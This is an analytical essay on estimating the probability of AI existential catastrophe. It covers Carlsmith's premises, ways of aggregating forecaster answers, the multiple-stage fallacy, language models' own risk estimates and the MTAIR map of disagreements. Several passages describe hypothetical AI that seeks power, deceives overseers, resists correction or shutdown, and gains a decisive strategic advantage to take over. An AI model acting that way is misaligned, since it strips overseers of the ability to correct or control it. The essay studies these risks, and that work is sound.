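Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly in response. The written reviews had not persuaded him, he didn't know how far to trust superforecasters on questions about 2070, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he thought he couldn't ignore the result, since higher numbers would have made him more confident. How much he changed his estimate depended on how much the result surprised him, and he thought he would have predicted lower numbers.

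His first reason is weaker than it looks, and he came close to saying so himself. Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give considerations that everyone already knows. Good forecasters may be better at this weighing, though their written arguments might not show it. But nobody can check whether their skill extends to this question, because they earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years.

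Estimates also differed widely between panels. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, including a few superforecasters, discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weekly meetings. Eleven of them then estimated the chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Their individual answers ranged from 4% to 98%, and their combined answer was 38%, compared with the 6% that Good Judgment got on a similar question. The group described itself as leaning somewhat towards effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. That leaning might explain the gap, or the weeks of discussion might, but the two numbers aren't enough to tell which.

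Carlsmith said that superforecasters in general reached lower estimates even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. He was thinking partly of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought superforecasters and specialists together. A participant commented on his post that their subgroup had barely argued.

For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, FRI later recruited 11 people sceptical of AI catastrophe and 11 concerned about it, and tried to find out why they disagreed. That is a better use of a panel than averaging its answers. The reviews and the superforecasters' answers both show where people disagree, and sometimes why. They can't show who is right, because a count of opinions can't replace an outcome that nobody has observed, and organisers partly determine a panel's answer when they choose whom to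 ask.

### Why medians do not multiply

The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but the median of their totals was 1%. A small invented example shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake:

| | First premise | Second premise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Judge B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Judge C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

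Each judge multiplies correctly, and the median total is 18%. Multiplying the two medians gives 81%, more than four times as much. If C is instead an optimist who answers 0.2 to both questions, the medians fall to 0.2 each and their product is 4%, while the median total is still 18%. The product of medians describes someone who takes the middle position on every premise, and there may be nobody like that on the panel.

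Open Philanthropy's reviewers resemble the first version of the example. Several of them have low totals because each gave a low answer to a different question: Wallace on feasibility (10%), Garfinkel on alignment (15%), the first anonymous reviewer on damage (10%) and Aschenbrenner on disempowerment (20%). Taking the median answer to each question removes all of these low answers. The twelve stated totals have a median of just under 3%, but the medians for the individual questions multiply to between 8% and 10%, depending on how one handles Soares's answers.

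This bears on a figure from the MTAIR project, which turned Carlsmith's argument into interactive software. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the median among the reviewers as 9.15%, with blanks where reviewers were reluctant to accept the decomposition. That is close to the product of the column medians and about three times the median of the reviewers' own totals, so it probably describes the imaginary middle reviewer. (The project also fitted a distribution to the reviewers' answers, to carry their disagreement through the calculation.)

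Asking each judge for a total before combining anything avoids the problem, but someone still has to choose how to combine the totals. The mean of the twelve reviewers' totals is about 17%, because Soares and Kokotajlo gave high ones. Depending on the method, the same twelve reviewers' answers give 3%, 9% or 17%. Geometric means give the same result whether the averaging comes before or after the multiplication, but a single zero makes the whole panel's figure zero, and one superforecaster put disempowerment at 0.0%.

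The direction of the error isn't predictable either. The product of the 21 superforecasters' medians was three times the median total when they worked alone, but a fifth of it by May 2023. Forecasters like the two whose totals far exceeded the products of their own answers could have caused this reversal, and so could a change in which forecasters were optimistic about which premises. Good Judgment had also asked whether the long chain biased people towards low numbers, which is a separate problem from how to combine their answers.

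### Asking the machines

In November 2026, a much larger panel of 241 language models from 33 developers gave much more uniform answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked them a question taken word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. It asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no date and doesn't limit how AI might cause the outcome, so the answers cover more than Carlsmith's chain does.

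Each model also gave a range that it was 90% confident contained the probability, chose one of four main causes, and added a short explanation. Kauk ran every model five times at each reasoning setting it offered, without web access, and averaged the runs. The comparison below uses the models' default settings:

| | 1,321 AI researchers | 241 language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
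| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

Averaging five runs makes the models look somewhat more alike than single answers would, but this explains little of the difference in spread between models and researchers. Judging by the variation Kauk found between repeated runs, single answers would have a standard deviation of about six points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

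Loss of control over AI was the main cause in 88% of answers, competitive pressure between companies or countries in 10%, failures inside organisations in 1%, and deliberate misuse in almost none. Kauk asked only for the most important cause, so these shares don't show how much each cause contributes to the 10% risk. A model that attributed 40% of the danger to loss of control and 20% to each of the other causes would still answer "loss of control" every time.

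The agreement is less impressive than it would be among 241 people who had answered separately, because the models learned from overlapping text. That text probably includes the original survey and many published estimates of "p(doom)", and the models' developers trained them further in similar ways. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and concluded that the answers were unlikely to be independent judgments. The models' median of 10% also lies between the researchers' median and mean, about where a summary of the published debate might fall.

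Statisticians have a formula for how much such dependence costs. If the errors of *n* judges all have correlation *ρ* with one another, the average of their answers is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

A group of 241 models is equivalent to about ten independent judges if the correlation between their errors is 0.1, and to two if it is 0.5. Both correlations are invented, and the real one can't be inferred from the narrow spread of the answers, because an error that every model shares shifts all the answers together and leaves the spread unchanged. Measuring that error would require knowing the right answer.

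Two of Kauk's findings suggest that the models were doing more than repeating an average. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate was 7.0% at the cheap end of the price range and 13.2% at the expensive end. Longer reasoning hardly changed the main estimate, but the maximum setting raised the top of the range by 2.7 percentage points compared with the medium one. The higher estimates from stronger models may reflect information about what systems like them can do. They may equally reflect greater absorption of the existing literature, in which the people who write most about AI catastrophe tend to be the most worried. Newer models gave estimates that were closer together but no higher, which fits either explanation. Kauk suggested checking whether the estimates track measured capabilities, and whether they persist when developers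 leave published estimates out of the training data.

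## Whether multiplying stages biases the answer

Good Judgment asked whether a long chain pushes answers down, a concern that predates Carlsmith's report. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares also works, named the problem the "multiple stage fallacy" in a 2016 Facebook post. He objected that listing the stages leading to an outcome, giving each a probability and multiplying them can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that then happen. If he is right, Carlsmith's 5% may reflect the number of his premises more than anything about AI.

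### Silver's forecast of the Trump nomination

Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver wrote that Trump would have to get through six stages, which Arbital's page *Multiple stage fallacy* lists as "free-for-all", "heightened scrutiny", Iowa and New Hampshire, "winnowing", delegate accumulation and "endgame". He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six halves gives 1.6%, which Silver reported as 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at about 75%.

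A surprising outcome doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, since about one in fifty events forecast at 2% should happen. Arbital concedes this and relies on the gap between the 25% chance the forecast implied for Trump once he had passed four stages and the 75% that markets gave him in March. That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because in August 2015 anyone imagining Trump past four stages had to average over narrow escapes and easy victories, whereas traders in March knew which had happened. Even if 75% was already the right figure in August, using it in place of 25% raises the forecast only from 1.6% to 4.7%, because most of the pessimism was in the first four stages.

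Fortune (2016) reported that Silver still gave Trump only a 12% or 13% chance in early January. In a post-mortem that May, quoted in the discussion thread *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low, but that 10% or 15% would have been reasonable and was roughly where a proper model might have put Trump. Over six stages, an average of 68% per stage gives 10%, and 73% gives 15%. By that standard, Silver's estimate for each stage was too low by about 20 percentage points, which is a fairly ordinary error in a single estimate, but multiplying the six stages compounds it.

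### Learning too little from the earlier stages

Yudkowsky argues that people make three mistakes when they multiply stages: they don't adjust later probabilities enough to reflect the earlier stages having happened, they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and they treat optional stages as required. A chain can contain one of these mistakes without the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

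For the failure to adjust, imagine that a hidden fact affects every premise. With probability 0.5 the world is "hard", and three premises each have probability 0.9. Otherwise the world is "easy" and each has probability 0.1. Taken alone, each premise has a probability of 0.5, so someone who ignores the connection gets 0.125. But every premise that comes true is evidence that the world is hard:

| | Probability taken alone | Chance the world is hard, given the earlier premises | Correct conditional probability |
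|---|---|---|---|
| First premise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second premise | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Third premise | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Product | 0.125 | | 0.365 |

The right answer is nearly three times the naive one. With six premises, the right answer would be 27% and the naive one 1.6%, a 17-fold difference. Carlsmith and Silver both knew the rule about conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky thought knowing it wasn't enough, because people who only imagine Trump winning four stages change their minds far less than people who watch him do it.

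Soares made the same point about Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that if the future matches the first two stages of somebody's list, some underlying force is probably driving the whole list, so the later stages deserve much higher probabilities. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested the force might be a fast or concentrated takeoff, a civilisation that handles risks badly, or simply that "Eliezer is right about stuff". He was also considering revising his disempowerment premise to tie it more closely to trillion-dollar damage. But he saw no direct connection between how hard alignment is, when AI arrives and how well people respond. If they are linked only because one school of thought might be right about all of them, how far to raise the later probabilities depends on how much one trusts that school.

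Open Philanthropy's reviewers seem to divide by general outlook. Ten of them gave separate figures for both alignment and disempowerment. The five who put alignment at 65% or more averaged 76% on disempowerment, and the five who put it at 50% or less averaged 35%. Although this correlation is between people rather than events, a reader who can't tell which group has better judgment should give more weight to the pessimists' disempowerment figures after learning that the pessimists were right about alignment.

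Ignoring the connection can also make a chain's answer too high. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a visible AI disaster, and governments fail to act in 70% of cases without one but only 30% of cases after one. The overall probability that they fail to act is 50%, so treating the two stages as independent gives a 25% chance of a disaster followed by failure to act. The correct figure is 15%, which is 50% multiplied by 30%. Carlsmith's chain partly fits this pattern because he believes in warning shots, while Soares expects society to waste any warning it gets, as he thinks it did with Covid-19.

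### Avoiding extreme probabilities

In March 2016 the markets' figure for Trump's last two stages was equivalent to roughly 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention. Yudkowsky remarked that these probabilities would have sounded very overconfident without a market supporting them. Someone who won't assign such high probabilities to individual stages can drive any overall probability towards zero by adding more stages, and a sceptic who wants a low answer has a motive to do so.

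Soares argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for the three-premise version in his appendix. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that this estimate was mostly a product of the method.

The coincidence matters less than it may seem to, because a pull towards the middle raises low probabilities as well as lowering high ones. Suppose each of Carlsmith's six figures had been pulled a quarter of the way from his real opinion towards 50%. Undoing the pull turns 65% into 70%, 80% into 90% and 95% into 100% (the maximum), but it also turns each 40% into 37%. The product rises from 5.1% to 5.9%. So reluctance to give extreme probabilities explains almost none of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and that of Soares, who put the risk at 77% or more. They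 disagree mainly about alignment and about what misaligned systems would do, and Carlsmith's figure for alignment was already below 50%.

Timidity about giving high probabilities matters far more for someone who thinks the premises are nearly certain, because six premises must average more than 98% to give a total of 90%. Soares's quick answers to the three-premise version gave a total of 77%. When he then tried the six-premise version, rounding to the nearest 5%, he got 69%. He took the drop as a sign that the longer format had lowered his estimate, and thought both figures were too low.

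### Optional stages and the cryonics estimate

Silver's list may have contained a stage that Trump could skip. Arbital notes that Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so the "endgame" never took place. In his original post, Yudkowsky thought alternative routes hadn't mattered much in Silver's case, though he had often seen people overlook them elsewhere. Carlsmith knew that his chain omitted some routes, but he told Soares that nearly every story of AI catastrophe involves strong incentives, hard alignment, enormous damage and the loss of human control.

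Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman rejected nearly all of the criticism. He said that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps having gone well, as he had noted in a footnote, and that he saw only one likely path to revival, so he had no alternatives to add. He also said that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance how high the probability must be for him to sign up. He admitted that the "other" categories in his first version had added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected.

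Kaufman also conceded that it is really hard to imagine three surprises and then think as if they had happened. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post illustrated this with Kaufman's cryonics figures, which implied roughly a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and stay frozen successfully. If that happened, the commenter argued, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later obstacles look smaller too.

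Kaufman defended the method by pointing to businesses that estimate what share of people will get through each step on the way to a sale. He said these estimates did a lot better than guessing the overall rate. That is a good defence of multiplication, but a company can count how many of the thousands of customers who reach the third step go on to the fourth, so the figure is already conditional on the first three. Nobody can make such a count for a step that comes after a trillion-dollar AI disaster.

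Several commenters disliked the name "multiple-stage fallacy" more than the argument behind it, because the name lets a critic dismiss a calculation just for having many stages. A critic who makes the charge should say which probability is wrong or which route to the outcome the calculation leaves out.

### Survival as the thing that needs many steps

Soares also raised an objection that no adjustment to the six numbers would answer. Soares thought Carlsmith's positive restatement of the argument changed nothing, because it still treated catastrophe as requiring several things to happen and survival as requiring only that one of them not happen.

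A proper test, Soares argued, would make survival the demanding outcome. He offered an example in which humanity gets to 2070 only if all of these hold:

- there are at least 20 years to prepare (50%);
- the technical problem of alignment is fairly easy (75%);
- the research community takes alignment seriously and is competent about it (60%).

The product is a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his own numbers, only the kind that a person trying to be suitably uncertain might give. He thought the arrangement fitted the problem better because humanity's task is delicate, while an AI that cares nothing for people has many cruder options. In his view, humanity has to use an AI system to stop all others from destroying the world, and then pass control to some process that can make the future good.

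Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that everything depends on the words "only if". People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. The size of this gap is easy to calculate. If *s* is the chance of survival when at least one of the three is missing, the total chance of survival is

0.225 + 0.775 × *s*

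With *s* at zero, this gives Soares's 22.5%. With *s* at 50%, it gives 61%, and reaching Carlsmith's 95% requires an *s* of about 94%. The three listed probabilities hardly matter compared with *s*, which the example sets to zero without discussion.

Carlsmith thinks arguments have a true degree of conjunctiveness, which a good formulation captures. Suppose someone claims that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. That claim has several unlikely parts, and it is right to multiply their probabilities. Where a common cause links the stages, he would make the cause a separate premise. For Trump, the premise might be "he is a very effective campaigner", with a separate allowance for his winning even if he isn't. Carlsmith described the choice of formulation as a matter of taste, which leaves two people with different tastes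 no way to settle a disagreement. Soares accepted that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but thought Carlsmith had put survival in the wrong group.

Eli Lifland, the reviewer whose six answers gave 30%, made a related objection. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players aim for a position from which they can expect to win. The equivalent for AI is a state where no developer will release a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to picture one system or group of systems and ask whether it would take over, so they can easily forget how many developers there might be. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. Lifland therefore thought very high probabilities could be justified even though they feel overconfident.

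Carlsmith answered that aiming for a good final state would bring in human misuse of obedient AI, mediocre futures and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that the report might have put more emphasis on the need for a state in which nobody releases dangerous systems. This reply doesn't answer Lifland's point, which concerns only how many chances there are for a catastrophe. But the point applies fully only if the developers' risks are independent. If all 20 use the same methods, which are either safe or not, their combined risk is close to 5% again.

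### Muddling through

Defining survival as a list of achievements excludes a future in which people never solve the problem properly but get by through constant repairs. Carlsmith had this kind of future in mind when he objected to the image of humanity pressing a big red button once with its fingers crossed. He expected developers to release systems in limited settings, learn what goes wrong, and withdraw them when they cause trouble. Any release could be fatal, but the probability that it is has to reflect what people have learned by then.

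Long lists of requirements for survival are also open to Yudkowsky's complaint. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, gives an example, although he uses it to criticise an optimist. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity must survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. A 99% chance of surviving each year sounds generous, but over a hundred years it implies a 63% chance of catastrophe. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1% and halves every decade as people learn, the total over the century is about 14%, even though the yearly risk never reaches zero.

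Defenders of staged estimates can add that a short argument has stages too. "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies" assumes that the system's goals are dangerous, that nobody corrects them in time, and that the system can defeat everyone who resists it. Someone who gives the whole sentence a 95% probability has implicitly given those assumptions probabilities that multiply to 95%, but nobody else can see them. Carlsmith thought any version of the argument needed at least two or three separate claims, so his three-premise version, which also gave about 5%, could hardly be an artificial attempt to lower the number.

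### The dispute over a five-stage estimate

Harms's example comes from a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger thought the danger serious but nowhere near certain, and named five things that could prevent a catastrophe. Each probability assumes that the ones above it have failed:

| What prevents catastrophe | Probability |
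|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training turns out to be enough to align them | 70% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the systems down | 60% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The probability that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple stage fallacy but said he had avoided it by making the probabilities explicitly conditional. He said Silver's stages were different because a candidate who got through the first three would very likely get through the rest, whereas a misaligned AI that has escaped notice might still be unable to kill everyone.

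Harms accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes good but accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three mistakes. The most specific charge concerns the two alignment stages. Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism about better methods included shaping an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the behaviour they want. But that stage applies only if such training has already failed. Harms asked why the two stages weren't combined into one with a probability of 91%. Merging them leaves the total unchanged, but it makes it easier to judge the claim that people have a 91% chance of solving alignment in time, by one method or another. A reader who would have put that chance at 70% gets a total of 8.6%, more than three times as high.

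Harms later added that part of his criticism might fail, because a commenter thought the blogger had used "RLHF" (a training method based on human ratings) as shorthand for all current methods. That reading would make the first alignment stage easier to defend but the second harder, because the second stage's 70% would have to come from methods that nobody is using yet.

Harms also listed routes that the five stages leave out. A single power-hungry system might hold humanity hostage even if nearly all others were aligned, competition might gradually push people aside, or something unforeseen might happen. He mentioned misuse too, although Bentham's Bulldog had given that a separate probability of 8%. The 2.6% estimate can still be accurate for what it covers, but these omissions limit what anyone can conclude from it about the total danger.

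Each side can also add stages to the other's argument. For a near miss to save humanity, somebody has to notice it, governments have to agree to act, the shutdown has to work, and the ban has to last. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all four is 41%, not 60%. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that a partial shutdown might be enough, which is the same reply Carlsmith made to Soares.

### Other ways to arrange the argument

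The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne also organised their analysis around ways to survive. They start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" includes a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to control their own destiny, and the period is the next few thousand years. Four "survival stories" could make a premise false:

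- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research;
- powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity;
- people can reliably detect and disable the systems that want to.

As in the blogger's version, catastrophe requires all four safeguards to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the others have failed, the risk is about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. This structure gives a reassuring answer to anyone whose estimates are near 50%, but not to someone whose estimates are much lower.

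Cappelen and his co-authors argued against the third story on the grounds that AI systems would have goals that conflict with those of some people, and would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc replied that nation-states also favour some people over others and come into conflict, but nobody treats this alone as a strong reason to expect them to destroy humanity. He added that the usefulness of power is weak evidence of how much of it an agent will want. A father has reasons to want some money and influence for his children, but he doesn't therefore seek them without limit. To complete the argument, Svarc said, one has to show that for a wide range of goals, a system's best option overall would be to seek power even if that meant destroying humanity.

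The structure helps here because Svarc's objection concerns only one story, so its effect on the total is easy to trace. Raising the third story's probability from 50% to 90% would cut the total from 6% to just over 1%. Svarc also praised the framework and pointed out that negating each story would give a list of "doom stories". Choosing one list over the other changes only the presentation.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, combine the two kinds of structure. Their four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier events in its branch, are that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over the main decisions in society (*p*₂), that its goals are misaligned (*p*₃), and that an AI whose goals were good at first can't be corrected when they stop being suitable (*p*₄). The last might happen if rapid growth caused severe environmental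 damage and the AI resisted a change of course. The probability of doom is

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

The first term covers AI that is misaligned from the start, and the second covers AI that goes wrong later. No AI can fit both, so the terms are added. Catastrophe requires both arrival and takeover, but only one of the two kinds of failure. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes mixtures like this as closer to reality than purely conjunctive models, such as Carlsmith's, or purely disjunctive ones, such as Soares's.

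Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for the four probabilities, so they made up sets of values to match well-known people's published totals and warned readers not to attribute the values to those people. Setting all four to 0.5 gives a total of 19%. If the technology is certain to arrive, setting takeover and misalignment to 0.3 each and failure of correction to 0.5 gives 20%. The totals are similar even though the first set includes a 50% chance that the technology never arrives and the second has people probably keeping control of it. The formula also implicitly assumes that a misaligned takeover always ends in extinction or permanent disempowerment. Giving people a 50% chance of surviving either kind of failure would halve every total.

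One way to compare these structures is to answer 50% to every question, which is roughly what a person with no information might do:

| Structure | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises, all required | 1.6% |
| Bentham's Bulldog's five safeguards, all of which must fail | 3.1% |
| Four survival stories, all of which must fail | 6.3% |
| Carlsmith's three premises, all required | 12.5% |
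| Growiec and Prettner's formula | 18.8% |
| Soares's three conditions for survival, all required | 87.5% |
| Six routes to catastrophe, any one of which is enough | 98.4% |

None of these numbers is credible. Their spread shows how much a model's structure can change the answer before anyone considers evidence about AI, and how much depends on people having good reasons for choosing probabilities other than 50%.

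### Experiments on splitting a question

Psychologists have found that people's estimates are biased towards such defaults, an effect called partition dependence. People start by dividing probability equally among the possibilities in front of them, then adjust too little. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked about next week's weather in two ways. "Will Sunday be hotter than any other day?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day be Sunday?" suggests seven. The event is the same, but answers to the first question were biased towards 1/2 and answers to the second towards 1/7.

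Every premise in a catastrophe chain is a yes-or-no question, so partition dependence pulls each answer towards 1/2. If six premises should each get 90% but get 80%, their product falls from 53% to 26%. If they should each get 10% but get 20%, the product is 64 times as large as it should be, though still tiny. The bias therefore lowers the total when there is good reason to worry and raises it when there is not. When someone instead has to divide 100% among six kinds of AI catastrophe and "no catastrophe", the bias pulls the answer towards equal shares, which would give catastrophe 86%.

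A related effect is that listing the ways an event could happen tends to raise people's estimates of its probability. *Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a more detailed description brings more reasons to mind. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen person's death. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%, but separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53%. Listing routes to catastrophe should inflate its estimated probability in the same way, and listing ways to survive should inflate the estimate for survival. The experiment's increases, by factors of about 1.3 and 1.7, would turn an estimate of 5% into about 6% or 8%. Later experiments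 found that listing atypical examples can lower the estimate instead, so a list of far-fetched disasters might make people less worried.

Another old result favours splitting. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) let people choose between bets on drawing coloured marbles. Most preferred a bet that required seven successes in a row, each with a 90% chance, to a simple 50% bet, although the seven-draw bet wins only 48% of the time. They also preferred the simple bet to one that required at least one success in seven tries at 10% each, which wins 52% of the time. People who judge a compound event as a whole tend to overestimate its probability if every step has to succeed, and underestimate it if one success is enough. An unsplit story of AI catastrophe with many necessary steps will therefore tend to seem too likely, and multiplying the probabilities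 of the steps can correct this. If there are many separate routes to catastrophe, the danger will tend to seem too small until someone combines their probabilities.

The possibilities left off a list may affect the answer more than how the list is divided. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be to blame. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a version without three of the main branches. They should have moved those branches' share to "other", raising it to 47%, but they gave it only 14%. Carlsmith's allowance of a percentage point or two for catastrophes outside his six premises is the same kind of judgment, so it may well be too small.

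## The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project and its map of disagreements

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to map the whole debate before estimating any probabilities, which is one way to avoid overlooking routes to catastrophe. Its team wanted the map to show which hypotheses people disagree about, how the answer to one question affects the answers to others, and which answers lead to which kinds of catastrophe. They published the map without probabilities, which they planned to add later.

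### The 2019 map

The project grew out of a diagram in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, who was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. They wanted to collect the debate's cruxes, the questions whose answers would change someone's view of the conclusion. Arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" lead from the questions to the problems, scenarios and research approaches that each answer favours.

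One crux is whether the first artificial general intelligence will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Someone who thinks so has reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction, and to want something close to a mathematical proof of safety before anyone builds it. Someone who expects a collection of specialised AI services can more easily accept fixing mistakes as they appear. People who find the concept of agency too vague can defer the question. Disputes about research methods may therefore stem from different expectations of what advanced AI will be like.

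Cottier and Shah warned that the arrows stood for evidence and loose relations, not logical implications. They also left out premises that the AI safety community already accepted, and focused on the danger of AI systems working against humans. Commenters on *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* pointed out other gaps, including deliberate misuse, when advanced AI will arrive, and whether developers will be careful without being told to.

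Another commenter began rebuilding the diagram in belief-network software in 2021 and found arrows missing. For example, nothing connected the hypothesis that current machine learning can reach general intelligence with the scenario of many powerful AIs. Cottier had earlier told a different reader that one connection wasn't strong enough to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". That rule is sensible for a picture, but a missing arrow in a Bayesian network means that two variables have no direct connection, so leaving one out for neatness can change the result of a calculation.

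### The team and its software

Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory led MTAIR, and Cottier joined the team. The laboratory funded the first year, while outside members volunteered. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, later supported most of the outside members, and another Johns Hopkins institute supported Englander.

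Team members drafted each part of the map from a literature review and their own understanding, then revised it using comments from other researchers. Starting in August 2021, they published eight posts, collected as *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, partly to get more comments. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022.

The project team built the map in Analytica, a program for drawing influence diagrams and later attaching numbers to them. A Bayesian network would have required them to decide early which variables were independent, and to redo large parts of the model if they were wrong. Analytica let them leave parts undefined and group related questions together.

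### Reading the diagram

An oval or rounded box represents a variable, such as a hypothesis, a disputed question or a quantity. A box with a bold outline represents a module, which opens to show its own diagram. Small squares represent AND, OR and NOT.

An arrow from one variable to another means that information about the first helps in estimating the second, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, one module contains analogies between AI and human evolution. These belong in the diagram because they can change someone's estimate of how fast AI will progress, even though they can't speed up that progress. The diagram contains no loops, although some arrows between modules have two heads. Analytica draws these when one module displays a copy of a variable from another.

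This use of arrows makes the map easier to build but harder to use for policy, one of the team's long-term aims. As in the example of rushed testing, a comparison of policies is valid only if the arrows represent causes. Some of MTAIR's arrows do, but they look the same as the others, so anyone who wants to know what an intervention would achieve has to work out which arrows are causal.

At the top level, the map runs from technical developments on the left to catastrophes at the bottom right. Its estimates of how and when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive draw on inputs that include computer hardware, AI research, neuroscience, competition between developers, and the analogies. HLMI is the team's term for the advanced AI whose effects the map describes.

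The middle of the map also covers takeoff, meaning how quickly and smoothly AI capabilities grow around the arrival of HLMI. It then considers whether training might produce "mesa-optimisers", learned systems that pursue their own goals, much as natural selection produced humans who pursue pleasure even when it doesn't help them reproduce. The green nodes cover whether research programmes will make HLMI safer, and the red nodes at the bottom right are the main outputs.

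A disagreement can involve several of these modules. If HLMI behaves like an agent, it is more likely to try to improve itself or design a successor. If it can feasibly do so, takeoff could be very fast, which would give people less time to correct mistakes. Two people who disagree about the danger can trace these steps backwards to find out whether they disagree about agency, self-improvement or the time available. Carlsmith's alignment premise, by contrast, combines many such questions in a single credence.

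### One path to catastrophe

The outcome that MTAIR calls "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI" begins with a failure to align the technology. This failure has three conditions, and all of them must hold:

- HLMI arises;
- people are unable to correct its behaviour as they go;
- nobody finds a way to align it in advance.

Correcting course is easiest if HLMI is corrigible, meaning it lets people change it or turn it off. It might be corrigible by default or because safety research succeeds. If it isn't, people have to notice bad behaviour and stop it. That becomes harder if the system is deceptive or seeks influence over people, and harder still if its capabilities are growing quickly. People might also use systems close to HLMI to solve safety problems faster than those systems advance AI capabilities. The team considered this more likely if early HLMI imitates or emulates humans.

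Alignment in advance has a separate module because some research programmes aim to get an AI's values right on the first attempt. If they succeed, the speed of later progress matters much less. The team found alignment in advance particularly difficult to model.

Misaligned HLMI becomes a catastrophe of this kind only if a project gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to dominate the world. Barrett and Baum's model also required this. A "project" can be a company team, a government laboratory, an army or a coalition, and includes the AI and anyone able to direct it. The first HLMI might gain the advantage before it has competitors, one of several might overtake the others, or a group of them might join forces. Governments, laws, institutions and other AI systems might prevent all of these outcomes.

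A project that is able to gain the advantage also has to pursue it. It could do so because its HLMI seeks influence, or because the people in charge order an obedient HLMI to seek dominance. The map therefore includes people using an obedient AI to take over the world, which Carlsmith's estimate excludes. The team assumes that a dominant project will cause an existential catastrophe if its interests would lead it to do so.

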